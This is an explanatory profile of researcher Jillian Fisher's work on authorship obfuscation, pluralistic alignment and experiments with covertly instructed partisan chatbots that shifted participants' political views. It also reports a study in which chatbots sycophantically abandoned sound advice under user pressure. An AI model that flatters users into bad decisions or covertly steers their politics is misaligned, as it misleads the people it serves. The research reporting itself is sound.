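# Jillian Fisher on politically biased AI and pluralistic alignment

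## Jillian Fisher's training and early work on disguising authorship

Jillian Fisher is a statistician and AI researcher known for experiments on how politically biased chatbots affect people's opinions and for work on pluralistic alignment, meaning AI that serves people with differing values instead of one averaged preference. Fisher studied mathematics and psychology at the University of Texas at Austin (BA, 2015) and statistics at Texas A&M (MS, 2019), then completed a doctorate in statistics at the University of Washington under the computer scientist Yejin Choi and the statistician Thomas Richardson. The doctorate ran from August 2020 to October 2025, according to Fisher's CV, but many web pages, including Fisher's own home page, still have the outdated label "PhD student".

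Fisher's early papers are mostly technical. One from 2023 deals with influence diagnostics, which measure how much a fitted model depends on individual data points. In 2024 Fisher led two papers on disguising who wrote a text, and co-wrote *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. Politics became the main subject in 2025, with a paper on the chatbot experiments and another arguing that AI cannot be politically neutral but can come closer to it. The authorship papers and the later work share the technical problem of changing how a language model writes without damaging the content.

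### Language models and alignment

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Given some opening text, called the prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, which is how the model can write and converse.

A model fresh from this training is a base model. It continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Given a request to rewrite a paragraph, for example, it may produce more requests. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions and human preferences, and the result is called an aligned model. Alignment more broadly means making an AI system act in line with human intentions and values. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare sample answers, developers fit a second model that predicts those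 ratings, and then they adjust the language model until the second model predicts high ratings for its answers. This combines many people's ratings into one score, and much of Fisher's later work starts from the question of whose preferences that score reflects.

### Authorship obfuscation

Writers differ in sentence length, punctuation, and how often they use small words like "if" and "up". A classifier trained on writing samples from several candidates can often use these differences to identify who wrote an unsigned text. Authorship obfuscation means rewriting a text so that nobody can identify its author from its style, while keeping its meaning. It could protect scientists who review papers anonymously, people who post in mental health forums, or whistleblowers.

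The danger of being identified grows with the amount of text an attacker has. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites a Reddit experiment in which an attacker placed the author among the top eight candidates 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with sixteen.

Ordinary paraphrasing doesn't solve the problem, because a paraphrase can keep the author's style. Style transfer rewrites a text in a specific style, such as Shakespeare's, whereas obfuscation can use any style other than the author's.

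### JAMDEC

In *JAMDEC*, Fisher, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to disguise authorship using GPT-2 XL, an open base model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They chose a small model for privacy, since pasting a sensitive draft into a commercial chatbot gives the undisguised text to a company. But GPT-2 XL is too weak to paraphrase well by itself, let alone disguise a style, so the method relies mostly on steering the model and checking its output.

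JAMDEC begins by choosing keywords, the words that the new version ought to contain. One tool, KeyBERT, picks words whose numerical representation is close to that of the whole text. The other method picks words that a language model gives a probability below 0.5, on the theory that a word that is hard to guess carries content. JAMDEC uses two models for this, GPT-2 XL and T5, and also accepts close synonyms.

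Then comes constrained diverse beam search. Beam search builds a sentence word by word while keeping a fixed number of promising partial versions, 50 in the main experiments. Left alone, it tends to produce near-copies of one sentence. Fisher and colleagues added a reward for variety and another for using the keywords, so that the search looks for candidates with a high value of

$$P(y \mid x) + \lambda_1 D(y, Y) + \lambda_2 C(y)$$

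where $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of candidate $y$ after the preceding text $x$, $D$ measures how far $y$ differs from the candidates $Y$ already chosen, $C$ measures how well it satisfies the keyword requirement, and the two $\lambda$s set the weights. On the scholarly test texts, the variety term raised the share of results that passed the later checks from about 17% to 49%.

In the last stage, one model estimates whether the original sentence entails the new one, a second scores its grammar, and JAMDEC discards any candidate that falls below a threshold on either. If no candidate passes both checks, JAMDEC returns the original sentence. A variant, JAMDEC + Stylo, instead applies a simple rule-based rewriter.

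As an illustration, take a sentence from the test data in which the writer states that "the body needs a specific amount of time to transfer calcium" to a fracture. The GPT-2 keywords for it are *stated*, *needs*, *of*, *transfer* and *calcium*. Those are real; the candidates here are made up. Suppose the search produces these:

- "As I stated, healing needs time, because the transfer of calcium to a fracture is slow."
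- "The doctor stated that the clinic needs a transfer of calcium tablets."
- "Stated needs of calcium transfer the slow."

All of the sentences contain every keyword. The entailment check should remove the one about the clinic, the grammar check should remove the jumbled one, and the one about healing goes into the disguised text.

JAMDEC did not always preserve a passage's meaning or change its wording. One test passage warned that a resentful ex can do great harm quickly. JAMDEC rewrote this as a sentence about an ex who is "short sighted and will do anything in his power" to take revenge, which kept the word "short" but lost the point about time. It left the next sentence, about opening accounts in the victim's name, unchanged.

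Fisher and colleagues tested the method on two collections. From a set of scholarly passages of about 500 words each, they drew groups of 3, 5 and 10 authors, with 27, 30 and 49 texts respectively. From diary-like blog posts from 2004, they drew groups of 5 and 10 authors, with 72 and 150 texts. They measured concealment by the drop rate, which is how much less often an authorship classifier identified the true author after the rewriting. They used two classifiers, an ensemble based on hand-designed style features and a neural network called BertAA. They measured content with an entailment score and language quality with a grammar score. This favours JAMDEC somewhat, because it selects its output by the same kind of score. The "task score" is the plain average of drop rate, entailment and grammar.

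The older methods in the comparison were Mutant-X (synonym swaps guided by a classifier), translation through German and French back into English, a rule-based program that moves style statistics towards an average, and a paraphrasing model. JAMDEC had the best task score in almost every group. Its lead was clearest with ten scholarly authors, where the ensemble's drop rate was 0.44, against 0.19 for translation. But on the same texts, BertAA identified the true authors slightly more often after JAMDEC's rewriting than before.

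Cost limited the comparison with GPT-3.5, an instruction-following model with 175 billion parameters, to the three-author group. GPT-3.5 hid authors better. Its drop rate was 0.23 against JAMDEC's 0.11 with the ensemble, and up to 0.13 against 0.04 with BertAA. In a group of 27 texts, a drop rate of 0.11 is about three texts. JAMDEC did better on grammar and content, so the task scores were nearly equal, at 0.59 against 0.57 with the ensemble and 0.55 each with BertAA.

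A program can also get a good average without concealing authorship at all. One that returned every text unchanged would score zero for concealment, close to 1 for content and perhaps 0.8 for grammar, for an average of about 0.6, which is higher than JAMDEC's. Similarly, in a side experiment in the paper, a lighter version of JAMDEC that left most sentences unchanged scored 0.59.

Human ratings are better evidence here. Paid online workers compared 102 short passages with their rewrites and rated JAMDEC at least 10% above the older methods at hiding style and level with GPT-3.5 at keeping content, but they marked it down for adding material. Hiding an author's identity is harder when the attacker expects disguises. When the researchers trained the classifier on both original and disguised texts, JAMDEC's drop rate on the three-author group was 0.04. When they trained it on disguised texts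 alone, the drop rate was −0.03.

Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that invented facts sometimes get past the filters. They also warn that a grammar check built on standard English may "correct" dialects such as African American English, and that spammers or people posting hateful comments could use the tool to avoid accountability.

### StyleRemix

JAMDEC does not adjust for who wrote the text. This is a weakness because polishing the prose may disguise a casual blogger's writing but not a professor's. *StyleRemix* (Fisher, Hallinan and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from the writing habits that distinguish a given author.

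They named seven elements of style: length, use of function words, reading grade level, formality, sarcasm, active or passive voice, and type of writing (persuasive, descriptive, narrative or expository). Each of the first six has two directions, "more" and "less", and the last has four, one for each type, for a total of 16. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite a shared set of paragraphs in each direction, then used the results to train 16 adapters for Llama-3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. These adapters, made with a technique called LoRA, are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed.

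To disguise an author, the program scores their writing on the seven elements, subtracts the average across all the candidate authors, and picks the elements on which this author stands out most. The adapters for those elements then shift the writing in the opposite direction. Their weight rises from 0.7, for an author within one standard deviation of the average, to 1.5, for one more than three standard deviations away. Users can see the chosen elements and weights and set them by hand. In one example, a blogger's "I was surprised, but not complaining lol" became "Initially, I experienced a notable degree of surprise".

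For the tests, the team assembled AuthorMix, a set of more than 30,000 paragraphs by 14 authors, including passages from speeches by George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump and from fiction by Hemingway, Fitzgerald and Woolf. This time they multiplied the scores for drop rate, content and grammar instead of averaging them, so an unchanged text scores zero. The table shows the StyleRemix variant with the best overall score in each domain, with all figures out of 100.

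| Domain | StyleRemix: drop rate / overall | JAMDEC: drop rate / overall | Llama-3 70B: drop rate / overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 41.2 / 21.2 | 29.2 / 9.4 | 16.8 / 9.5 |
| Novels | 35.6 / 16.5 | 24.9 / 8.9 | 11.3 / 6.9 |
| Scholarly | 11.5 / 3.5 | 6.1 / 2.3 | 2.5 / 1.4 |
| Blogs | 42.0 / 20.4 | 56.4 / 15.4 | 18.9 / 10.9 |

StyleRemix has the best overall score in every domain, ahead of a general model almost nine times its size. Fisher and colleagues chose the number of adapters for each domain by this same score, which probably inflates StyleRemix's results a little. On blogs, JAMDEC hid authors better but kept far less of the content (45.1 against 74.2). Nearly every method did poorly on scholarly prose. In human ratings, StyleRemix came first with 69.9%, close ahead of plain Llama-3 8B with 66.3%.

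Combining five or more of the adapters lowered grammar scores by about 16%. The team tested only English and repeated the warning about malicious users.

### How the methods hold up in 2026

The general models in these comparisons are now several generations old, and both methods have done worse in newer tests. In *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested them on emails by seven people from the archive of Enron, the collapsed energy company. A word-frequency classifier scored 0.825 at identifying who wrote the original emails, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.14. After JAMDEC, it scored 0.816. A version of StyleRemix that moved everyone towards one common style cut the score by 11.5%, but the adaptive version, which treats each author differently, raised it to 0.970.

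Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rewriting, which gave each author a distinct new style. That seems plausible given how StyleRemix works. If it makes an unusually casual writer's text formal enough, that writer may become recognisable as the formal one, at least to an attacker who has rewritten samples to learn from.

JAMDEC protects authors better when the attacker has only one of their posts. In Ma and colleagues' test with 250 bloggers, an attacker with one undisguised post placed its author in the top eight 52.4% of the time, and JAMDEC cut that to 12.8%. But when the attacker pooled 16 disguised posts from the same account, the attacker succeeded 83.6% of the time. Ma and colleagues' own method, which chooses rewrites for a whole account together, reduced that to 61.4% using the newer model Phi-4. JAMDEC also took about 18.5 times as long to run and often lost core information.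 Both groups were presenting rival methods, so they had no particular reason to make Fisher's perform as well as it could.

A plain prompt may now be enough to hide much of an author's style. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters describe an author's habits from five samples, then rewrite the author's texts without those habits. On posts by ten bloggers, the attacker's score fell from 66.45 to 26.02 out of 100. They didn't run JAMDEC or StyleRemix, so the results can't be compared directly, but their method resembles StyleRemix without the adapters.

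Their results also leave it unclear whether tailoring the disguise to the author helps. When they left out the description and just told the model to write neutrally, the attacker did slightly worse on the blogs (24.10) and slightly better on a set of online reviews (22.64 against 20.76). In *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025) similarly suggested that giving models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek facts about the writer may have made the original style harder to mask.

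## The 2024 roadmap to pluralistic alignment

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that when the people whose ratings go into RLHF want different things, developers should treat their disagreement as information. For example, if half want blunt advice and half want gentle advice, averaging their ratings treats the disagreement as noise around one right answer. The paper defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic and three ways to test for it, and reports an experiment suggesting that current alignment methods reduce one kind of pluralism.

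The computer scientist Taylor Sorensen led the work, and Fisher is third of its twelve authors. The experiment's code is on Fisher's GitHub account, which suggests that Fisher played a large part in running the experiment, but the definitions are the group's joint work.

The group's reasons are partly practical, since people with different values want to customise their tools and one averaged score can't show how well a general-purpose model serves each of them. They also argue that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and that results become less fair when many institutions rely on similar systems.

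### Three kinds of pluralism

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the definitions with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers, so the model would set out all three positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. If $W(x)$ is the set of reasonable answers to a question $x$, a model $\mathcal{M}$ is Overton-pluralistic when $\mathcal{M}(x) = W(x)$, meaning that it gives every reasonable answer and no unreasonable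 ones.

The main weakness is that somebody has to decide what is reasonable. The roadmap suggests polling people and setting a minimum level of support, perhaps with extra restrictions for safety. The model may give a fringe claim the same standing as a well-supported one if the threshold is too low, or leave out minority views if it is too high. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the case against a single averaged target but would allow pluralism only above an "objective floor".

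Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a given perspective when asked. If a user asks the model to prioritize people with limited mobility, it should reason from that priority, perhaps by supporting the expansion with exemptions for disabled drivers. The perspective could also be a culture or a school of philosophy. The danger is that a model asked to answer as a member of some group may produce a stereotype.

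Faithful steering can also do harm. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) estimated how much each fact about an applicant counted in a set of historical German credit decisions. Personal status and sex, recorded as one item, counted about as much as housing. A model that faithfully copied these decisions would also copy their discrimination.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. If asked about car-free streets many times, the model would favour the broad expansion in about half its replies. This is useful for simulating a survey but not for customer support. The approach also depends on whether the model should match the opinions of the city, the country or everyone online. A model that matches a population will also repeat that population's harmful opinions in proportion.

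Even a perfect overall match can hide serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer some option. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still gets the overall figure of 50% right, despite being badly wrong about both groups. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises the broader objection that all three definitions take too little account of how power and institutions shape people's values.

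One model may not be able to meet all the definitions at once. An Overton-pluralistic model would give the same three-sided answer every time, while a distributional one would give different one-sided answers.

### Three kinds of benchmark

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, and most benchmarks measure a single objective. Sorensen and colleagues proposed three alternatives.

A multi-objective benchmark reports separate scores for several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One model beats another only if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one, so several models can share first place.

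A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can move between different balances of those objectives on request. If $f$ is a formula for weighing the objectives and $\mathcal{M}_f$ is the model steered towards $f$, the benchmark could add up $f(\mathcal{M}_f)$ over many such formulas. The roadmap identified no standard test of this kind for language models. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, later built two such benchmarks from existing datasets. In one, the model must choose the reply that best fits a requested profile of six moral values, such as care and authority. Each value has seven levels, so there are 117,649 possible profiles.

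A jury-pluralistic benchmark estimates how much each member of a chosen panel would like an answer, then combines their scores with an explicit rule. For jurors with scores $j_1, \dots, j_n$, the roadmap gives this family of rules:

$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{j_1^{1-\alpha} + j_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} \quad \text{for } \alpha \ge 0 \text{ other than } 1$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the rule penalises inequality. When $\alpha = 0$, the rule is the plain average of the jurors' scores. When $\alpha = 1$, it is the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the $n$ scores multiplied together. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the unhappiest juror's score counts.

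Suppose three jurors score one answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The first, more divisive answer has the higher average, 0.63 to 0.57, but the lower minimum, 0.1 to 0.5. The milder answer takes the lead when $\alpha$ is about 0.4, and is clearly ahead at $\alpha = 1$, 0.56 to 0.43. The formula doesn't determine which $\alpha$ is right, but developers must state their choice to use it. Using it also assumes that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's.

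### Values that cannot be traded off

The trade-off and jury benchmarks both turn competing values into one number. Sorensen and colleagues concede that many philosophers think some values can't be traded off, and that trade-off benchmarks, like most of machine learning, are incompatible with this view.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains the problem with a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student must choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home with his elderly mother. He finds neither option better. If they were exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as being slightly more useful in the fight, should make him prefer it. It doesn't, so for him the options are neither ranked nor equal. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Giving each option a single score can't represent this, because one score must be higher than the other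 or the two must be equal.

A multi-objective benchmark avoids combining the scores, but it doesn't show which choices are hard. Wang notes that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both count as undominated options, since each is better in some respect, yet nobody finds that choice difficult. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that written principles don't solve the problem either, because a system must still decide which principle takes priority in each case.

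This objection undermines the idea that a jury score measures what is truly best. It does less damage to the benchmarks as practical tools, because a developer has to release some model, and an explicit rule lets others dispute the trade-off. It barely affects Overton pluralism, because an Overton-pluralistic model can present competing answers without ranking them.

### Base models against aligned models

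The roadmap's experiment tests the hypothesis that current alignment techniques can reduce distributional pluralism with respect to internet users. The reasoning is that a base model learns to predict the next word in web text, so it does best by giving each continuation about as often as people write it. Further training towards preferred answers does not tend to preserve these proportions.

The team gave multiple-choice questions to base and aligned versions of several models. They took 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international opinion survey questions, such as whether divorce is morally acceptable. They also used the 120 items of the Machine Personality Inventory, which are statements such as "Make friends easily" that people rate for how accurately they describe them. Each prompt began with three sample questions and randomly chosen answers, so that even a base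 model would continue with an answer letter. The team recorded the probability of each letter and averaged over five prompts.

They compared these probabilities with the human percentages using the Jensen-Shannon distance. This measure takes the average of the two distributions, calculates how far each diverges from that average, and returns the square root of the mean divergence. Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and a larger distance means a worse match. For scale, the team put the distance between Japanese and American respondents at 0.26.

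| Model | US opinions: base / aligned | Personality: base / aligned |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (aligned version: Tulu) | 0.38 / 0.52 | 0.22 / 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 / 0.56 | 0.37 / 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 / 0.53 | 0.42 / 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 / 0.52 | 0.29 / 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.44 |

The aligned version matched people less well than the base model in every case except GPT-3 on the personality test. The results for Japan and Germany followed the same pattern as those for the US. The GPT-3 result is hard to interpret. OpenAI no longer offered the original models, so the team compared davinci-002 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and couldn't confirm that the first was the base of the second. Japanese respondents' answers were closer to Americans' answers than even the best base model's were.

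Much of the effect comes from how widely a model spreads its answers. Entropy measures this spread, and is 0 when all the probability falls on one answer and higher when the probability is more spread out. On the opinion questions, average entropy was 0.99 for American respondents, 1.4 for base Gemma and 0.81 for aligned Gemma. Compared with the respondents, the base model was too spread out and the aligned model too concentrated.

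To test whether spread alone explained the results, the team shuffled each model's probabilities among the answer options, which keeps the entropy the same but destroys any information about which answers people favour. Distances mostly rose, so the original probabilities did contain some of that information. But on the US questions, shuffling raised Gemma's distance by 0.09 both before alignment (from 0.36 to 0.45) and after it (from 0.52 to 0.61), so the gap between the two versions stayed at 0.16. Aligned Gemma's probabilities may therefore contain as much information about American opinion as base Gemma's, and it may score worse only because it concentrates them on too few answers.

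The experiment supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. It covers a handful of fairly small models, and the probability of an answer letter may not reflect what a model writes in conversation. The people surveyed are not a sample of internet users. Since the developers used different and partly unknown training methods, the results can't show which technique causes the change.

Later tests on newer models have mostly given the same result. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), with Fisher as fifth of eight authors, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on seven datasets. The base version was closer to the target in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was on a task about random draws from an urn, not human opinion. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports the same effect across model families, with a gap that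 widened over successive Qwen generations.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found the problem of spread again at a larger scale. Answers from a base Llama model with 70 billion parameters had 1.22 times the spread of human survey answers, while answers from every model with further training had less spread than the human ones.

But a model can describe a population's opinions accurately without answering as that population would. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) found that base models were better at giving answers in the same proportions as people do, while models with further training were generally better at stating those proportions. This fits the shuffling result. Someone who wants to know how opinion is divided may therefore do better to ask an aligned model for the percentages than to sample its answers.

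### Whether aligned models give fuller answers

The roadmap left open how alignment affects Overton pluralism. People might reward balanced answers, but they also tend to like assertive ones. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) posed 434 contested questions, five times each, to base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and had GPT-4 label each reply "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly picked a side. The aligned model gave many more "both" answers and varied less from one attempt to the next. Its replies averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model.

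On a second set of open-ended questions, they found that most of what the aligned model left out was unhelpful. On this evidence, alignment puts into one reply some of the variety that was spread across separate replies. However, a "both" label shows only that an answer covers two sides, and many questions have more than two.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage by asking people whether they felt represented. They recruited 1,208 Americans and wrote 60 questions. For each of three questions, participants wrote their own view, rated answers from eight models, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint. They counted a viewpoint as covered if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

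They found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only two of them, the call for stricter laws (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting the viewpoints by popularity would raise that to about 0.66. Across all the questions, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. The score was still only 0.687 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models represented it.

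Raters in a separate study tended to see models that covered more viewpoints as more politically slanted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out minority views. The correlation was moderate (−0.41) and came from only seven models, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Building pluralistic systems

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, tried to achieve all three kinds of pluralism without retraining the main model. Fisher is fourth of the seven authors. They trained six small "community" models on news and social media from the left, centre and right. Given a question, each one writes a comment, and what happens next depends on the goal:

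- For Overton pluralism, the large model summarises all the comments in one answer.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and answers from that.
- For distributional pluralism, it works out answer probabilities from each comment separately, and the system averages them, using weights such as each party's share of registered voters.

The method increased the coverage of relevant values by 68.5% on average, according to Feng and colleagues' automated measure. It also raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 60.0% to 73.0% at judging whether a value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. Accuracy rose less, from 53.1% to 56.4%, when ChatGPT predicted a demographic group's most common survey answer. If the system represents a community poorly, developers can add that community by training one more small model.

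Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that this evaluation relied mainly on automated value detection and on comparisons between pairs of answers. These can show that one answer is more pluralistic than another, but not how much of the range of human views it covers. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) points out that the method also ignores variation within each community.

In Spectrum Tuning, Sorensen and colleagues train a base model on task descriptions, each followed by many valid answers in random order, such as different people's replies to a survey. The next answer can't be predicted with certainty, so the model does best by matching each answer's probability to how common it is. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, trained on some and tested on others from separate sources. On the same 21 comparisons, the resulting models were closer to the target than base models in ten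 cases, about as close in ten and further away in one. But they did worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models on standard tests of ability and often failed to follow requests such as "in five words".

### Agreement within a conversation

These tests compare answers across many questions or attempts. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that such comparisons miss what happens when a user pushes back. RLHF tends to make models sycophantic, meaning they agree with whoever they are talking to. A model that leans towards each user's opinion will look diverse across all its users, even though each user hears only their own view. In steerable pluralism, a model also takes on a user's perspective, but at the user's request.

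In one of their examples, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The model explains the risks, but endorses the plan after the user insists without offering a new argument.

They wrote 198 such exchanges and ran all of them on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of them on GPT-4o. After the user insisted, Claude moved towards the user's view 73.2% of the time and GPT-4o 81.4%. Human coders judged that only 18.4% of Claude's changes of position, and 11.2% of GPT-4o's, were based on new reasons. The share of Claude's replies acknowledging that a view was only one among several also fell, from 24.7% before the pressure to 11.6% after it.

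The researchers present this as an illustration, since they wrote the prompts themselves and tested only two models. Parts of the design probably also make the models look worse. In a third of the prompts the user's original claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it could be reasonable. The coders also had instructions to count ambiguous cases as giving in.

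## Experiments on whether biased chatbots change political decisions

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model with a partisan bias, a tendency to judge and present matters in favour of one political party, can sway its users. Tests of sycophancy measure influence in the other direction, from users to the model. Participants chatted freely with the model about political questions, whereas earlier studies of slanted AI text had mostly used fixed passages or impersonal tasks.

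### Design

The team recruited 299 US adults, 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans, through Prolific, a paid research platform. They randomly assigned each person to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot for the whole study. All three were GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, with a hidden instruction added to every message. The liberal chatbot was told to respond as "a radical left US Democrat", the conservative one as "a radical right US Republican" and the neutral one as "a neutral US citizen". The instructions for the biased chatbots also set their position on each topic and prohibited words like "liberal" or "conservative". Participants learned about the possible bias only afterwards.

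As a check, the researchers gave the chatbots the Political Compass Test, a 62-question quiz that places people on an economic and a social scale. The neutral chatbot declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions, the conservative one on 6% and the liberal one on none.

In the opinion task, each person discussed one topic that conservatives usually support and one that liberals usually support. The conservative topic was either covenant marriage, which requires counselling beforehand and limits the grounds for divorce, or unilateralism, meaning the US acts alone in foreign affairs. The liberal topic was either the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against wildlife and plant trafficking, or zoning for multifamily housing. The researchers picked obscure topics so that few people would start with firm opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, such as "I support keeping the Lacey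 Act of 1900", sent the chatbot between 3 and 20 messages, and rated the statement again. In the first rating they could say they didn't know enough, but in the second they had to take a side.

In the budget task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veteran services. They sent a first plan to the chatbot for feedback, discussed it under the same message limits and submitted a final plan. The liberal chatbot had instructions to favour education and welfare, and the conservative one to favour safety and veterans.

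### Effects on opinions

Fisher and colleagues analysed each party separately with this model:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L + \beta_2 C + \epsilon$$

$Y$ is a person's change of opinion, positive for conservative shifts and negative for liberal ones. $L$ is 1 for people who used the liberal chatbot and 0 for everyone else, and $C$ does the same for the conservative chatbot. $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ measure each biased chatbot's effect compared with the neutral one, and $\epsilon$ is random error. An asterisk marks effects that were statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

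| Topics and participants | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative topics, Democrats | −0.85* | 0.98* |
| Conservative topics, Republicans | −0.79* | 0.19 |
| Liberal topics, Democrats | 0.01 | 1.44* |
| Liberal topics, Republicans | 0.20 | 1.42* |

Five of the eight effects are significant, all in the direction of the chatbot's bias. Because this is an ordinal logistic regression, a coefficient of 1.44 means the odds of a more conservative shift were about 4.2 times as high with the conservative chatbot as with the neutral one.

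One of the five effects, that of the liberal chatbot on Republicans (p = 0.03), is shaky. It would miss the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers used when planning the sample size, to allow for testing two chatbots in each group. It also loses significance among people with no prior knowledge of the topic, although that sample is smaller and the estimate barely changes.

Fisher and colleagues think the conservative chatbot had little effect on Republicans' views of conservative topics because Republicans already agreed with it. On liberal topics, even the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties to the left, so the liberal chatbot had little room to move them further. The researchers suggest that on obscure issues people lack the usual signals from party leaders about which side to take. For instance, a conservative who learns about the Lacey Act might like its criminal penalties.

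The two largest effects in the table, the conservative chatbot's 1.44 and 1.42, are differences from a group that had moved left, so part of each may come from people staying where they were instead of moving right.

### Effects on budgets

The budget results are stronger. Twelve of the 16 comparisons with the neutral chatbot (two biased chatbots, two parties, four spending areas) were significant at the 0.05 level. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points, when people talked to the chatbot biased toward the opposing political side.

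| Spending area | Democrats, conservative chatbot | Republicans, liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veteran services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

A Democrat who began with 25% for each area and changed the budget by these averages would end with 19.3% for education, 22.3% for welfare, 28.0% for safety and 30.5% for veterans (the total is over 100% because of rounding). But these are before-and-after changes, and people also revised their budgets after talking to the neutral chatbot. Compared with that group, the Democrats' changes on education and veterans were significant, but those on welfare (p = 0.08) and safety (p = 0.13) were not.

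In one conversation, a Democrat objected that schools were already underfunded. The chatbot replied that safety and veterans should come first, and after some discussion the participant moved ten points from education to veterans.

People treated the chatbot more like an adviser in the budget task. Nearly half asked for its opinion on the budget, compared with about 6% in the opinion task, where four out of five began by asking what the topic was. The instructions encouraged people to ask for its opinion by presenting the chatbot's feedback as help with the final decision. Changing an imaginary city's budget had no consequences for participants, so the shifts may be larger than a real mayor's would be.

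Fisher and colleagues write in their discussion that people shifted even more when the chatbot shared their politics, but most of their results show the opposite. In the opinion task, this was true only of Republicans on liberal topics, where the conservative chatbot's effect was 1.42 and the liberal one's was 0.20. In the other three comparisons, the opposing chatbot had the larger effect. In the budget task, participants from both parties made their largest changes with the opposing chatbot. This may be because people who already agree with a chatbot have less room to move towards it.

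### How the chatbots argued

To study how the biased chatbots argued, the team used GPT-4 to label the budget conversations. The labels covered 23 persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values or authority, and framing, meaning which aspects of an issue an argument emphasises.

The three chatbots used similar persuasion techniques (p = 0.07, so a modest difference is possible), but their framing differed clearly (p ≤ 0.001). Compared with the neutral chatbot, the liberal one differed most on fairness and economics, and the conservative one on security, health and safety, and policy evaluation. Researchers checked 5% of GPT-4's labels and accepted about 95% of those, but they didn't look for techniques or frames it had missed.

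The study didn't test whether framing mattered more than persuasion, although the technology news site GeekWire reported that framing "proved more impactful than persuasion". The researchers randomised which chatbot people used but not how it framed its arguments, so they can't tell whether framing caused the shifts. The framing also follows partly from the instructions, since a chatbot told to seek money for public safety will naturally talk about security.

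### How far the results generalise

The experiments show that a chatbot strongly instructed to take a side can move people's answers within a few messages. They don't measure the effect of an ordinary chatbot's slant, which is probably much weaker than that of a "radical" partisan. Even the comparison group talked to a chatbot instructed to be neutral, although the University of Washington's press release, *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025), calls it a "base model". Audits can measure how far deployed chatbots lean.

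Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that they used one model, recruited an unrepresentative online sample and measured only immediate effects. Two much larger studies from December 2025 address some of these limitations. But the researchers explicitly instructed their chatbots to persuade, so these studies, like Fisher's, provide little evidence about unintended slant.

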